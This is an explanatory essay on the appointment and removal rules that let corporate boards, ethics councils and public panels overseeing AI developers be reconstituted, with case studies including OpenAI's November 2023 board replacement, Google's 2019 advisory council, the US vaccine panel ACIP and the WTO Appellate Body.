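# Appointment and removal rules that keep AI safety oversight from being reconstituted

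## Oversight bodies and the ways to replace their members

An oversight body is a board, trust, committee or agency with the power to check a company, an executive or a government. Those that oversee AI developers include boards of directors, trusts that elect directors, ethics committees that review new models, and public regulators. The overseen party is the executive, investor, owner or government that the body exists to check.

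The work of oversight bodies varies a good deal. In *How to design an AI ethics board*, Schuett, Reuel and Carlier (2023) list six tasks: advising the directors, overseeing model releases, supporting risk assessments, reviewing how a company manages risk, interpreting its ethical principles and hearing from whistleblowers. They consider the decision to release a model one of the most important points for intervention.

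A charter or statute may give an oversight body a veto, but the veto has no effect unless members vote to use it. An executive who has lost a confrontation with the body can therefore look for members who will leave its powers unused. Abolishing those powers is more conspicuous and often requires a change of charter or law. Reconstitution means changing an oversight body's members, size or powers so that it no longer checks the overseen party. How hard that is depends on the clauses on nomination, terms, dismissal and voting.

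### Who elects and removes directors

Directors supervise a company's business and choose its chief executive. Shareholders own the company, and usually they alone can elect, remove and sue directors, according to a post by the AI developer Anthropic on its own governance. Most large American companies incorporate in Delaware, so that state's default rules matter more than most. Under the Delaware Code's *General Corporation Law, Subchapter IV. Directors and Officers*, the holders of a majority of the voting shares can remove any director, or the whole board, for any reason or none (removal at will). The main exception is a board with staggered terms, where only some seats open each year. Shareholders can remove those directors only on a stated ground such as misconduct or incapacity (removal for cause), unless the certificate of incorporation, the company's founding charter, provides otherwise.

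Different classes of stock can carry different voting rights. A company's certificate of incorporation can give the holders of one class the right to elect one or more directors, and only those holders can then vote to remove those directors without cause. A company can therefore give control to someone who has no claim on its profits, by issuing them a class of shares that is valuable only for its vote.

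Trustees or a nonprofit parent can hold the power to choose a company's directors. Trustees use that power for a stated purpose and not for their own benefit. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, for example, elects most of Anthropic's directors, and its members have no financial stake in the company. Trustees who also choose their own successors form a self-perpetuating body. A nonprofit parent is an organisation without owners that controls a for-profit company, as the OpenAI Foundation does by appointing OpenAI's directors. Since a nonprofit has no shareholders, its charter has to specify the appointing power, meaning the person or group entitled to fill a seat. This may be a membership, an outsider or the sitting board.

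Both Anthropic and OpenAI are public benefit corporations, for-profit companies whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' interests. The form gives directors latitude. *Wachtell Lipton Discusses Delaware Chancery Decision on Public Benefit Corporations* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2026) reports that a Delaware court held in July 2026 that directors of such a company need not maximise shareholder value when they approve a change of control. The case concerned MPower Financing, a student lender, and a deal that would raise the combined stake of two existing lenders from 25% to nearly 85%.

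That latitude does little to keep a well-meaning director in office. Under the Delaware Code's *General Corporation Law, Subchapter XV. Public Benefit Corporations*, directors owe no duty to the members of the public who would benefit from the purpose, and only shareholders with at least 2% of the shares (or, in a listed company, $2 million worth if that is less) can sue over a failure to balance the interests. Directors free to weigh a mission may also approve a transaction that gives someone else the power to replace them, as the MPower deal shows. Under the default rule, a holding of 85% of the votes is ample to remove an entire board.

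### Eight routes to reconstitution

An overseen party can change an oversight body's membership, or get round it, in at least eight ways.

- Refusing to renew a term. In 2016 the United States objected to a second term for Seung Wha Chang on the Appellate Body, the World Trade Organization's seven-seat appeals tribunal, as *United States Continues to Block New Appellate Body Members* (2019) recounts.
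- Dismissal. In June 2025 the US health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., removed all 17 members of the Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices (ACIP), the federal vaccine panel, according to CIDRAP's *Kennedy removes all ACIP members, eyes replacements*.
- Pressing members to resign. Most of the OpenAI directors who dismissed the company's chief executive in November 2023 agreed within days to give up their own seats, under pressure from staff and investors.
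- Adding seats. Three critics of management are a majority on a board of five; if the appointing power creates two more seats and fills them with allies, the critics are three out of seven.
- Leaving seats empty. The United States blocked new appointments to the Appellate Body until, in December 2019, it had fewer than the three members it needs to hear an appeal, as JURIST's *US blockage of judges disables World Trade Organization appeals court* (2019) reported.
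- Changing who is eligible. Delaware law lets a company's bylaws prescribe qualifications for directors, so a new bylaw demanding ten years in corporate management would shut out most academic safety researchers at the next election.
- Amending or dissolving the body. Google ended its AI ethics council in April 2019, nine days after announcing it.
- Moving its powers elsewhere. In January 2026 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), which ACIP advises, cut the list of routine childhood vaccinations without the panel.

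Under Delaware law, the bylaws, or a procedure they lay down, set the number of directors unless the certificate of incorporation does. A group that controls the bylaws may therefore never need to remove anyone, because it can add seats instead.

The WTO's Appellate Body lost its members through a combination of non-renewal and unfilled vacancies. The WTO makes appointments by consensus, so a single member state can block one by formally objecting. This gave a government that had lost cases before the tribunal a veto over who sat on it. In June 2026, *US again extends Appellate Body paralysis amid DSS reform talks* (Kanth, 2026) reported the 98th American refusal, this time of a request from 130 WTO members to fill the seats.

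In the case of the vaccine panel, the overseen party tried several routes in turn. ACIP only makes recommendations, but American health insurance law refers to them. According to Medical Economics (2026), a federal court relied on that link when it found that the CDC's leaders had no authority to revise the vaccine schedule on their own. In March 2026 the court blocked the revision and the appointments of Kennedy's new members. *CDC clears path for 2nd vaccine advisory panel overhaul* (Becker's Hospital Review, 2026) reported that a notice three weeks later renewed the panel until April 2028 and set out the secretary's authority to choose its members, chair and vice chair. Secretaries already appointed the members, but in the past they had usually done so in rotation, working from the nominations of scientific and medical organisations.

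Sometimes members resign, and the overseen party can replace them without using any of these routes. In 2022 Axon, which makes tasers, announced without consulting its ethics board that it would develop taser-equipped drones for schools. Nine of the board's eleven members resigned. Schuett and colleagues note that Axon later announced a new board, which gives feedback on a limited number of products.

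### Google's 2019 council

Google's Advanced Technology External Advisory Council is the clearest case of an oversight body with no protection against being reconstituted. Walker (2019) announced its eight members on 26 March 2019 in *An external advisory council to help advance the responsible development of AI*. They included a behavioural economist, a philosopher of information, a former US deputy secretary of state and Kay Coles James, president of the conservative Heritage Foundation. They were to serve through 2019, meet four times and consider hard cases under Google's AI principles, such as facial recognition. Their role was to give recommendations (Reuters, *Google to pull plug on AI ethics council*, 2019), and Google had no obligation to follow them.

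Nearly 2,500 Google employees signed a petition to remove James over her views on immigration, the environment and LGBTQ people, according to MIT Technology Review's *Hey Google, sorry you lost your ethics council*. Another member, the economist Alessandro Acquisti, resigned in protest at how Google had set up the council. On 4 April Google told a reporter that it was ending the whole eight-seat council, and Piper (2019) made the decision public in *Google cancels AI ethics board in response to outcry*. Google had chosen the members and written the remit, and Walker's announcement had included no procedure for removing an individual member.

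The objections that ended the council came from employees, not from an executive protecting a launch, and the council had not blocked a product, so this was not retaliation. But the case shows that the company could end the council without breaking a contract, needing an outside vote or giving notice.

Some of the experts whom MIT Technology Review consulted afterwards wanted a successor with real authority, including a veto over projects. Without tenure, such a council could have stopped one project, but Google could then have dissolved it just as quickly. Schuett and colleagues see the same weakness in any ethics board inside a company, since senior management or the directors can disband it at their discretion. An external board with a contract is in a stronger position because it can legally bind the company. However, the worst legal consequence of defying it is liability for breach of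 contract, and Schuett and colleagues expect few companies to make so strong a commitment.

### Two questions to ask of any rule

Appointment and removal rules vary, but they can be compared by identifying the smallest group that can replace a majority of the body and how long that would take.

Google alone could dissolve its council at any time, and it chose to do so after nine days. How quickly a majority of ACIP can be replaced depends on whether members can be dismissed before their terms end. CIDRAP's *RFK announces new ACIP members, including vaccine critics* reported that Kennedy, acting alone, removed 17 people and named eight replacements two days later. His department calculated that if he had been able to fill seats only as terms ended, the new administration could not have chosen a majority until 2028. The appointing power and the seats are the same in both cases, so the difference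 comes from the power to dismiss members.

When a rule requires a group to agree before members can be replaced, the group's independence matters more than its size. A requirement that ten people agree is weak if all ten report to the chief executive, and a shareholder vote is weak if one founder holds most of the votes. A group can also disable a body by blocking appointments, even if it can't install its own candidates. One government emptied the Appellate Body this way, although no single government could have packed it. Staggered four-year terms slowed the process but didn't stop it, and about three and a half years passed between the objection to Chang and when the tribunal fell below three members.

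Written rules can also protect members less than they appear to. Federal law allowed a president to dismiss a member of the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection and competition agency, only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance in office". President Trump dismissed Rebecca Kelly Slaughter in March 2025 without alleging any of these, and in June 2026 the Supreme Court upheld the dismissal by six votes to three, as NPR's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026) reported. The president can therefore remove all the commissioners at will, despite the wording of the law.

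A successful lawsuit over the vaccine panel suspended its votes but left the country without a working panel. Judge Brian Murphy found in March 2026 that Kennedy's selection of members had broken a statute requiring balanced advisory committees. Georgetown CCF's *Court order presses pause on new ACIP committee* (2026) adds that Kennedy had also skipped the usual appointment process without giving a reason. By then the new panel had voted three times to change vaccine recommendations. Murphy suspended those votes and blocked 13 appointees. The government says this leaves the panel without a quorum, the minimum number of members who must be present or in office for a body to act. Raymond's *US appeals court weighs block on Kennedy’s vaccine panel appointments* (2026) reports that by early October the panel had not met since the ruling, and appeal judges were questioning the legal basis for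 blocking the appointees.

### When the overseers are wrong

There is a serious case against making members of an oversight body hard to replace. A body whose members nobody can remove may be mistaken, serve its own interests, or do nothing, and the rules that protect its members then make those problems harder to correct.

Kennedy's department made a version of this argument. BioWorld's *US HHS guts vaccine advisory committee* quotes its accusation that the previous administration, which had named 13 of the 17 members in 2024, was trying to "lock in public health ideology". The complaint about timing has some force regardless of the quality of the replacements, whom Murphy called "distinctly unqualified". An elected government would otherwise have waited most of its term for a majority on a panel that shapes its health policy.

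The United States made a more detailed case against the Appellate Body. It objected that the tribunal gave opinions on issues it did not need to decide, reviewed findings of fact when the treaty limited it to law, and overran a 90-day deadline. It also objected that members kept hearing appeals after their terms had ended, under a rule the tribunal had written for itself. At least the deadline complaint had a clear basis in the treaty, which states that proceedings shall "in no case" exceed 90 days. In December 2018 the European Union, China, Canada, Mexico and others proposed amendments on several of these points, and the United States rejected them. The American complaints may have been partly sound, but the remedy affected every WTO member. *EU statements made at the regular Dispute Settlement Body meeting* (EEAS, 2026) dates the loss of guaranteed access to a binding two-stage process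 to 11 December 2019.

Idleness is harder to document, but Schuett and colleagues warn that a board with too high a quorum or voting threshold may be unable to adopt decisions, which biases it towards inaction. Secure tenure would keep such a board in place, and the company could still cite it as evidence of oversight.

Anthropic kept an override over its trust because, it wrote, "it is also rare to get something like this right on the first try". An override is a vote by which outsiders, usually shareholders, can amend, bypass or dissolve an oversight body without its consent. Schuett and colleagues prefer a narrower rule that allows removal only by a special majority and for a special reason, such as a breach of the board's code of conduct, and never for the substance of a member's decisions. That rule deals with misconduct but offers no remedy against members who are honest, diligent and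 wrong, so a mistaken majority can stay until enough seats turn over to replace it.

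## How OpenAI's board was replaced in November 2023

In November 2023, no investor or employee had the right to remove OpenAI's directors. The board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, on Friday 17 November. By the following Wednesday, Altman had his job back, and three of the four directors who had dismissed him had agreed to leave the board. Many of the details became public only in spring 2026, at the trial of a lawsuit by Elon Musk, a co-founder, who accused OpenAI of abandoning its charitable mission. The judge dismissed his claims, according to KTVU's *Federal jury verdict sides with OpenAI's Altman over Elon Musk*.

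### Who could remove a director

In 2023 a nonprofit, OpenAI, Inc., controlled the for-profit company that built the models. The nonprofit's January 2016 bylaws, filed with California's attorney general as part of OpenAI's *Initial Registration Form* (2017), made the directors its only members. Only members could elect or remove directors, set the number of seats (between one and seven) and amend the bylaws, so the directors decided who sat on the board. A majority was enough for any of these decisions, and directors could be removed without cause. Elections were due every year, but directors stayed in office until their successors took over.

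Outsiders had no vote, and investors in the for-profit company, especially Microsoft, had little formal say in its governance. Fortune (2023) noted that week, however, that they had a good deal of informal influence because they supplied the capital.

A board meeting required at least 48 hours' notice to every director, and the board could act in writing only if all the directors signed. But the directors were also the members, and a majority of the members could act in writing without telling anyone beforehand. Four of the six directors could therefore remove the other two from the board without warning. The remaining four could then sign a unanimous consent dismissing the chief executive, for any reason or none.

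OpenAI may have amended these bylaws before 2023. It had evidently changed or ignored the seven-seat limit, because the board must have had nine members at the start of that year. AIPressRoom lists three departures: the investor Reid Hoffman in January, Shivon Zilis in March and the former congressman Will Hurd in July. Nobody replaced them. If the 2016 majority rule still applied, those vacancies cut the votes needed to remove a director from five to four.

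### The six directors

Three of the remaining directors ran the company: Altman, president and board chair Greg Brockman, and chief scientist Ilya Sutskever. The three outside directors were Quora chief executive Adam D'Angelo, AI policy researcher Helen Toner and technology entrepreneur Tasha McCauley. On 16 November, Sutskever, D'Angelo, Toner and McCauley signed a document that ended Altman's employment and made chief technology officer Mira Murati interim chief executive, according to *Mira Murati's deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman's ouster* (Field, 2026).

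The trial showed that directors had been trying to unseat one another for some time. According to *I Actually Thought He Was Going to Hit Me*, Brockman testified that he had supported removing D'Angelo, or at least keeping him out of some discussions, and that the board had once voted on whether Zilis should stay. In October 2023, Toner published an article that Sutskever remembered as praising Anthropic, a competitor. In *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, he recalls discussing with Altman whether she should leave the board and says he supported the idea at one point. If every director attended, the three executives on the board would have needed a fourth vote to remove her.

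Sutskever had also been considering Altman's removal for at least a year. *Ilya Sutskever's OpenAI Deposition* (2025) quotes him as saying that he was waiting for departures to change the board's majority. At the request of the three outside directors, he then wrote a 52-page memo accusing Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying". He sent it only to them, as a disappearing email, because he thought Altman would find a way to end the discussions if he learned of them.

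The two outside directors whose testimony the jury heard, McCauley and Toner, described a series of problems rather than a single offence. McCauley spoke of lies, resistance to oversight and complaints from senior staff (The Mendocino Voice, 2026). Toner described a "pattern of behavior" involving honesty and candour, and said she had learned of ChatGPT's release from screenshots on Twitter (Robertson and Lopatto, 2026).

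### From the dismissal to the staff letter

The public announcement gave one reason for Altman's dismissal, that he had not been "consistently candid" with the board. Brockman said he had not known beforehand about the meeting to dismiss Altman. The other directors also removed Brockman from the board, and he resigned from the company.

Under the 2016 text, Brockman was entitled to notice of any board meeting, and any action in writing needed the signature of everyone still on the board. Altman's dismissal therefore followed the rules only if the four had first removed both men as directors, but Fortune reported that Brockman was removed shortly after Altman's dismissal. The four may have signed the papers in a different order from the one reported, or OpenAI may have changed the clause.

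The directors soon lost the staff's support. McCauley testified that she and other board members heard reports that Altman and Brockman were calling employees to say there had been "an evil coup". The board was counting on Murati, who had supplied most of the screenshots in Sutskever's memo, to keep the company stable. Toner testified that Murati was "remarkably passive" and showed no interest in telling her team that her own complaints had contributed to Altman's dismissal. *OpenAI前CTO回忆奥特曼被罢免* (凤凰网科技, 2026), a Chinese report, summarises a June 2026 interview in which Murati gave a different account. She said that she acted quickly because the board's decision might destroy the company, and that it probably would have fallen apart if Altman had not returned.

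Her text messages fit parts of both accounts. She and Altman exchanged 78 messages over 14 hours, starting on Sunday evening. She told him about the board's position and said she hoped Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, could help to undo it. On Sunday night the board issued a statement standing by its decision and replaced her with Emmett Shear, a former chief executive of the streaming site Twitch.

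On Monday 20 November, employees sent the board a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft. Murati was the first to sign. Field reports more than 750 signatures, while the Chinese report gives more than 700 out of about 770 staff. The law firm Foley & Lardner (2024) says that over 90% of employees demanded Altman's reinstatement and the board's resignation in the letter. Sutskever also signed. According to Fortune (2026), he said at the trial that he did so to keep the company from being destroyed.

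Employees also had money at stake. When the board acted, a sale of staff shares to outside investors was pending at a price that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, and the company's collapse would have ended it. The sale gave many of the signatories a reason to want the old management back, whatever they thought of Altman. It is hard to say how much this influenced them. Sutskever, the only director who signed, testified that he had not been worried about losing his equity.

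### Microsoft's offer

Nadella offered jobs to Altman, Brockman and any OpenAI employee who wanted to follow them. Luciano-Adams (2026) reported in *Microsoft CEO Testifies in Oakland Trial, Defends Partnership with OpenAI* that by 18 November, the day after the dismissal, Microsoft's lawyers were drawing up papers for a new company to employ them.

Nadella said he made the job offer because staff were already planning to quit and he didn't want other companies to recruit them. Toner testified that the offer made the threat to quit far more credible and gave Altman more leverage to demand his job back. Both accounts can be true, because staff may have been angry enough to resign but hesitated until someone promised them all jobs together.

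The offer also weakened the board's best reply to the executives. Sutskever recalled executives telling the directors at a meeting that OpenAI would be destroyed if Altman did not return, and that this would be inconsistent with its mission. Toner answered, in substance, that it would be consistent. A nonprofit board can take that position because its duty is to a purpose, not to the survival of a business. But if the staff moved to Microsoft, they would go on doing much the same work with no nonprofit board above them. Toner said the offer "changed the calculus for us" about how best to pursue the mission.

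### Bargaining over the seats

The parties were already negotiating over board seats that weekend. Altman wrote in the messages to Murati that D'Angelo was trying to get the board to agree to a "configuration", and that he and Nadella had told D'Angelo it didn't work. Early on Monday, Murati told Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, that they were "close to having the board resign".

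A court exhibit shows that Altman discussed candidates for the new board by text with Nadella, Scott and Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, on Tuesday 21 November. GeekWire reported the candidates' names after the court released an unredacted version. Scott responded to Diane Greene, a former head of Google's cloud business, with a "strong, strong no". Nadella testified that he objected to her and to Bing Gordon, a former Amazon director, because of their ties to Microsoft's competitors. He suggested Sue Desmond-Hellmann, a former chief executive of the Gates Foundation, who later joined the board.

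By the evening Altman was proposing a board of Bret Taylor, a technology executive; Larry Summers, a former US treasury secretary; and D'Angelo. Altman would return as chief executive without a board seat. Smith thought Summers too "mercurial", and Altman asked the Microsoft executives whether they could accept the arrangement. His proposal became the settlement, under which Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board and Taylor became chair. The two new directors outnumbered D'Angelo, the only one who stayed. Microsoft later took a non-voting observer's seat, which it gave up in July 2024.

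Musk's lawyers argued that a profit-seeking company had in effect chosen a charity's directors. Nadella answered that Altman had started the discussions and that the board could have ignored his suggestions. Taylor testified that the outgoing board technically appointed the new one. Both men were right about the formal procedure, but Altman, whom the board had just dismissed as chief executive, had drawn up the list of new directors and cleared it with Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, before the board voted.

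None of the people Nadella suggested for the board had a background in AI safety. Asked why, he said that he hadn't thought safety was the problem and that the board needed maturity. Rosie Campbell, who worked on safety at OpenAI, testified that she was concerned because the new directors lacked the safety experience of the old ones.

### The review and Altman's return to the board

The new board commissioned the law firm WilmerHale to examine the dismissal. According to the published summary, which Fortune (2024) described on 8 March 2024, the firm attributed the dismissal to a "loss of trust" between the directors and management. It found that the old board had acted within its "broad discretion" but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". It also found that the directors had not realised the dismissal would destabilise the company and had given Altman no chance to respond to their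 concerns.

The review's finding that the board acted within its discretion matters most for appointment and removal rules, because it means the directors had the power to fire Altman. Its finding that his conduct did not require removal deserves more caution, because the directors who commissioned the review held their seats under the settlement that brought him back, and OpenAI published only a summary.

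Altman rejoined the board the same day. His exclusion had been the old directors' main remaining gain, and it lasted less than four months. A self-perpetuating board chooses its own members, so a promise to keep someone off it lasts only as long as later directors want to keep it. Under the 2016 bylaws, Altman also regained a vote on electing and removing the directors who supervised him.

### How the seats changed hands

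Altman's side changed the board only by pressing members to resign. No one dismissed Toner or McCauley, packed the board against them or let their terms run out. Musk's complaint, as published by HackerNoon (2024), alleged that Altman and Microsoft "leveraged their positions" to force out a majority of the board. The word "leveraged" fits because neither had a board vote at that point.

The departing directors could have kept their seats. Once Altman and Brockman were off the board, four members remained. After Sutskever changed sides, Toner, McCauley and D'Angelo still held three of the four votes, enough to reject every proposed successor or remove Sutskever. If D'Angelo had also changed sides, Toner and McCauley could have blocked any motion against them by attending and voting no. The 2016 bylaws allowed directors to resign at any time, so the resignations broke no rule.

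A board's protection can be measured by the smallest group that could replace a majority of its members and how long that would take. By this measure, OpenAI's rules protected directors very well from outsiders but very poorly from each other. Investors could not replace a majority of the six directors, however many of them agreed, but four directors could do it in an afternoon. The actual replacement took five days and required the signatures of nearly all the staff, as well as a company able to employ them all.

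### Would other seat rules have changed the result?

Longer board terms would have made no difference, because nobody in this dispute was waiting for a term to end and the directors could already stay until they chose to elect someone else.

An outside appointing power, such as an independent trust, might have changed who came next. Toner and McCauley could still have resigned, but they could not have handed their seats to people whom Altman and Microsoft had vetted, and the text messages of 21 November would have been only suggestions to the trust. But the employees could then have addressed their letter to the trust and made the same threat to leave. The trust's members would have had the advantage of not having fired anyone, and could have looked for safety-minded candidates the staff would accept. It is doubtful that they would have found them in a few days, while staff were leaving.

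A ban on negotiating over board seats would have addressed what happened more directly. The directors could still have discussed Altman's job, his conduct or an investigation, but not their own seats. But a ban cannot stop a director from resigning, and a resignation timed to coincide with an agreement is hard to tell from one that is part of it. The directors could also have repealed the ban by majority vote that same evening, because they had the power to amend the bylaws. It would have held only in a document that they could not change alone. And if staff had refused to work under the old board at all, the ban would have left the directors with nothing to offer them.

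A fixed list of successors, agreed by the board in calm conditions and used whenever a director left, would probably have helped most. It would have separated the decision to leave from the choice of a replacement, so the threat could have led directors to resign without also producing a friendlier board. This rule has the same weakness, since Altman could have refused to return unless the directors scrapped the list. People willing to join the board in normal times might also have declined to join during a revolt.

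Two of the four rules, outside appointment and a successor list, could have affected who sat on the next board if the directors had been unable to waive them. None of the four would have kept the original directors in place.

### Poor preparation or overwhelming leverage

One explanation of the outcome is that the board did its job badly. Sutskever called the process "rushed" and blamed the directors' inexperience in board matters. Nadella, who was not a neutral witness, called it "amateur city" and said that nobody ever gave him a specific reason for the dismissal. Atkins (2026), in *OpenAI Ouster About Governance, Not Bad Counsel, Pros Say*, reported that bad legal advice was blamed in testimony, but outside experts thought poor governance was the more likely cause. On this view, a better-prepared board would have secured Murati's public support first, spoken to Microsoft before Altman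 did, and given the staff reasons they could judge.

The list is persuasive, but the evidence might not have held up if it had been published. Sutskever admitted that much of his memo rested on what Murati had told him, including claims about Altman's and Brockman's previous jobs, and that he had not checked those claims with the people concerned. He had also thought he knew Altman's position on whether a new model, GPT-4 Turbo, should go through a safety review, but later realised he did not. Checking would have meant asking more people, and Altman might have heard about it.

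The removal rules probably made this worse. Any director could lose a seat without notice if four colleagues signed, and Altman had recently discussed Toner's departure with one of the four people who would vote against him. Directors who ran a slow, open inquiry therefore risked being removed before they finished it. A rule allowing removal only for cause would not have helped them once the staff revolted, but it might have let them spend October gathering first-hand evidence and giving Altman a hearing.

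The rival explanation is that no rule about board seats can withstand a credible threat by staff and investors to leave. An AI company's value lies largely in its researchers and its access to computing power, and both can go elsewhere. If they do, a board that keeps its seats may have very little left to oversee. Toner's testimony supports this explanation, because she said the directors changed their judgement about the mission, not that they lost legal power. Murati's messages point the other way. The night before the letter went out, she told Altman that it "wouldn't matter" because the directors didn't care if everyone quit. She was wrong about enough of the directors for the board to be replaced.

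But the threat was credible only because of facts that someone could have changed beforehand. Nearly everyone signed, after a weekend in which Altman's supporters supplied most of the explanations. Microsoft, an investor, could hire the entire company, and apparently nothing prevented it. The revolt might have been smaller and less united if the board had told employees more, or if an investment agreement had stopped Microsoft from hiring the staff as a group. Neither measure is a rule about board seats, and California law disfavours contracts that restrict hiring. The evidence therefore favours the second explanation for the loss of the seats, and the first for the speed and completeness of the board's defeat.

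Fried and Reiter (2026), in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry’s Risk*, treat OpenAI as a case in which directors endangered investors and also damaged their own mission. Jesse Fried, a law professor, told Gioino (2026), in *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto*, that the directors had thought Altman could not be trusted to lead a safe OpenAI, and that he stayed while the safety-minded directors and leading researchers left. That description of the result is hard to dispute, but judging the decision requires a comparison with what would have happened if the four directors had done nothing, and Toner's seat was already under discussion by October 2023.

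## Who chooses the members

Organisations fill seats in four main ways: sitting members choose their successors, an executive nominates candidates and another body confirms them, separate trustees appoint members, or a committee drawn by lot chooses them. An overseen party that has no vote may still influence the choice by suggesting candidates, as Altman did at OpenAI, by commenting on them, or by having picked the people who vote.

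### Sitting members choose their successors

The members of a self-perpetuating body choose new members by looking for candidates, consulting anyone they are obliged to consult, and voting. The overseen party can take part directly if it holds seats, as OpenAI's executives did in 2023. Even without a seat, it can choose the first members, since a company's founders or directors normally appoint them.

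A company can influence who joins its oversight body if it has a right to be consulted. Anthropic's trustees, for example, elect new trustees in consultation with the company. A company that only hears a name shortly before the vote has little influence. But if it can suggest candidates or object to them in private, members who want a good working relationship with management may never hold a vote on anyone management would find difficult.

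Self-perpetuation can also make a small majority permanent. Suppose four members of a seven-member board are inclined to check the chief executive and three are inclined to support him. If one critic retires, the remaining six are split evenly, and one wavering critic is enough to seat a fourth supporter. The supporters then have the votes to fill every later vacancy. The critics could have kept control in the same way if they had stayed united, which is why people who trust the first members like this method.

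### An executive nominates and another body confirms

At the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, the president nominates the governors and the Senate confirms or rejects them. The overseen party therefore chooses the nominees. The confirming body can reject a nominee but cannot choose its own, so it can only hold out for one it dislikes less, while an executive who is content with an empty seat can hold out longer.

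Confirmation is most useful when the executive and the confirming body want different things and both need the seat filled. If the executive's allies control the confirming body, confirmation adds a delay and some publicity, which can still matter. Kennedy, for example, could start refilling the vaccine panel within days because nobody had to confirm his choices.

Shareholders of a listed company are in a similar position to the Senate. They elect the directors, but the sitting board usually proposes only one candidate for each seat, and the chief executive may have helped choose that candidate.

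### Directors who join during a chief executive's tenure

Jeffrey Coles, Naveen Daniel and Lalitha Naveen, in *Co-opted Boards* (2014), measured co-option as the share of directors who joined after the current chief executive took office. If six out of ten directors arrived later than the chief executive, co-option is 0.6. A second version weights directors by their length of service. The sample covered large American listed companies from 1996 to 2010.

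As co-option (the share of directors who joined the board after the chief executive took office) rose, chief executives were less likely to be dismissed for poor company performance. Their pay rose without becoming more closely tied to performance, and investment rose too. Coles and colleagues also found that the share of the board made up of independent directors who predated the chief executive predicted how closely the board monitored management better than the usual measure, which counts all independent directors. A director can therefore meet the formal test of independence and still be a weak check on management.

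The effects of co-option are hard to isolate because it grows with a chief executive's time in office, and executives who last may simply be good at the job. Coles and colleagues controlled for tenure and also used the stock exchange rules of the early 2000s, which forced some companies to recruit more independent directors at a time the chief executive had not chosen. These steps make a causal reading more plausible but don't amount to a randomized experiment.

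Later studies of misconduct mostly agree. Zaman and colleagues (2021), in *Fiduciary Duty or Loyalty?*, found more corporate misconduct where boards were more co-opted. Khanna, Kim and Lu (2015), in *CEO Connectedness and Corporate Fraud*, found that fraud was more likely where the chief executive had appointed more of the senior executives and directors. But Chintrakarn and colleagues (2016) linked co-option to higher research and development spending, and suggested that executives who worry less about dismissal invest for the longer term. These findings are compatible, since job security may encourage a chief executive to be patient and also protect one who misbehaves.

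Co-option is a crude measure when applied to a single board, as OpenAI shows. Of the five other directors in office when the board dismissed Altman, only Toner had joined after he became chief executive in 2019, and she voted against him. The settlement raised co-option to two-thirds, as the theory would predict, but the measure is based on when directors arrived, not on who wanted them there. These studies also looked at ordinary companies, where dismissing a chief executive after poor returns is only a rough stand-in for a board's willingness to stop an unsafe product.

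### Separate trustees appoint

Another approach is to let trustees who do none of the oversight choose the members. The IFRS Foundation is a nonprofit whose International Accounting Standards Board writes the accounting rules that companies in much of the world follow. Companies and governments sometimes want those rules softened. Under the foundation's *Constitution* (2021), 22 trustees appoint the accounting board's members, normally 14, and set their pay, but must stay out of technical matters.

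A nominating committee of the IFRS Foundation's trustees recommends candidates to become trustees, an outside firm checks their backgrounds, and all the trustees approve the names before sending them to a Monitoring Board, according to the foundation. The board's members are public authorities, including the European Commission, Japan's Financial Services Agency and the US Securities and Exchange Commission. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority joined in 2023, according to the IFRS Foundation Monitoring Board.

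The Monitoring Board approves trustees by consensus, so one authority can block a candidate, much as one government could block appointments to the WTO's Appellate Body. Blocking trustees would do less damage, and do it more slowly, because those already in office could carry on and the Monitoring Board has no vote on who joins the accounting board, which writes the rules. A government that wanted to choose the accounting board's members would first have to win over a majority of the trustees.

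Trustees can meet with 60% present, which means 14 of the 22, and most decisions need only a simple majority of those voting. Eight trustees could therefore fill a seat on the accounting board. The same eight could apparently dismiss a board member for poor performance, misbehaviour, incapacity or breach of contract, and "poor performance" leaves a lot of room for judgement. The trustees' own seats are considerably better protected, since removing a trustee takes 75% of all trustees, or 17 votes.

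The first trustees, who would choose everyone else, could not be chosen through this process. In December 1999 the foundation's predecessor, which was about to be replaced, appointed a committee to select them. The predecessor's members approved the new constitution the following May.

Governments have put pressure on the accounting board without changing its membership. In October 2008, during the financial crisis, the European Commission had legislation ready to exempt European companies from part of the rules on valuing financial assets. The board's trustees, then called the IASC Foundation trustees, agreed to let it suspend its normal procedure, and the board allowed companies to reclassify certain assets without first holding its usual consultation. David Tweedie, who chaired the board, told British members of parliament that a European exemption would have wrecked the effort to agree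 on common rules. Accountancy Age's *Tweedie nearly quit after fair value change* (2008) reports that the members of parliament accused the board of "caving in".

Nobody had to replace a board member, because the Commission could take away the board's users, just as OpenAI's staff could take away the company its directors oversaw. The 2021 constitution would make a repeat harder, because the board cannot drop the public comment period on a draft rule and can shorten it only in exceptional circumstances and with the approval of 75% of the trustees.

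The SEC has similar influence over the foundation because it helps to vet the trustees and controls access to the largest capital market. In September 2025 its chair, Paul Atkins, warned that the United States might reconsider letting foreign companies report under the international rules if the accounting board lacked "full, stable funding", Thomson Reuters reported. He also wanted the foundation to put accounting ahead of "specious and speculative issues", a reference to its work on climate reporting, according to Bloomberg Law's *SEC Chair Threatens Global Companies' Accounting Flexibility* (2025).

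In August 2026 the IFRS Foundation (2026) proposed shrinking its accounting board and its newer sustainability reporting board from 14 members each to between eight and 12. It gave its long-term finances as the reason and did not mention the SEC. The boards would shrink gradually as terms end, so nobody would be dismissed. The trustees can make this change with 17 votes after a public consultation. The Monitoring Board can advise them, but the constitution gives it no vote on amendments.

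Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews the company's decisions on whether to remove posts from Facebook and Instagram, also has trustees, but Meta appointed them. In 2019 the company, then called Facebook, created a trust with $130 million to pay the board's members and staff. The company picked the four co-chairs, then chose the other early members jointly with them. For later vacancies, a committee of sitting members selects candidates and the trustees formally appoint them. The company and the public may suggest names. Sitting members therefore come close to choosing their own successors, with the trustees as a check.

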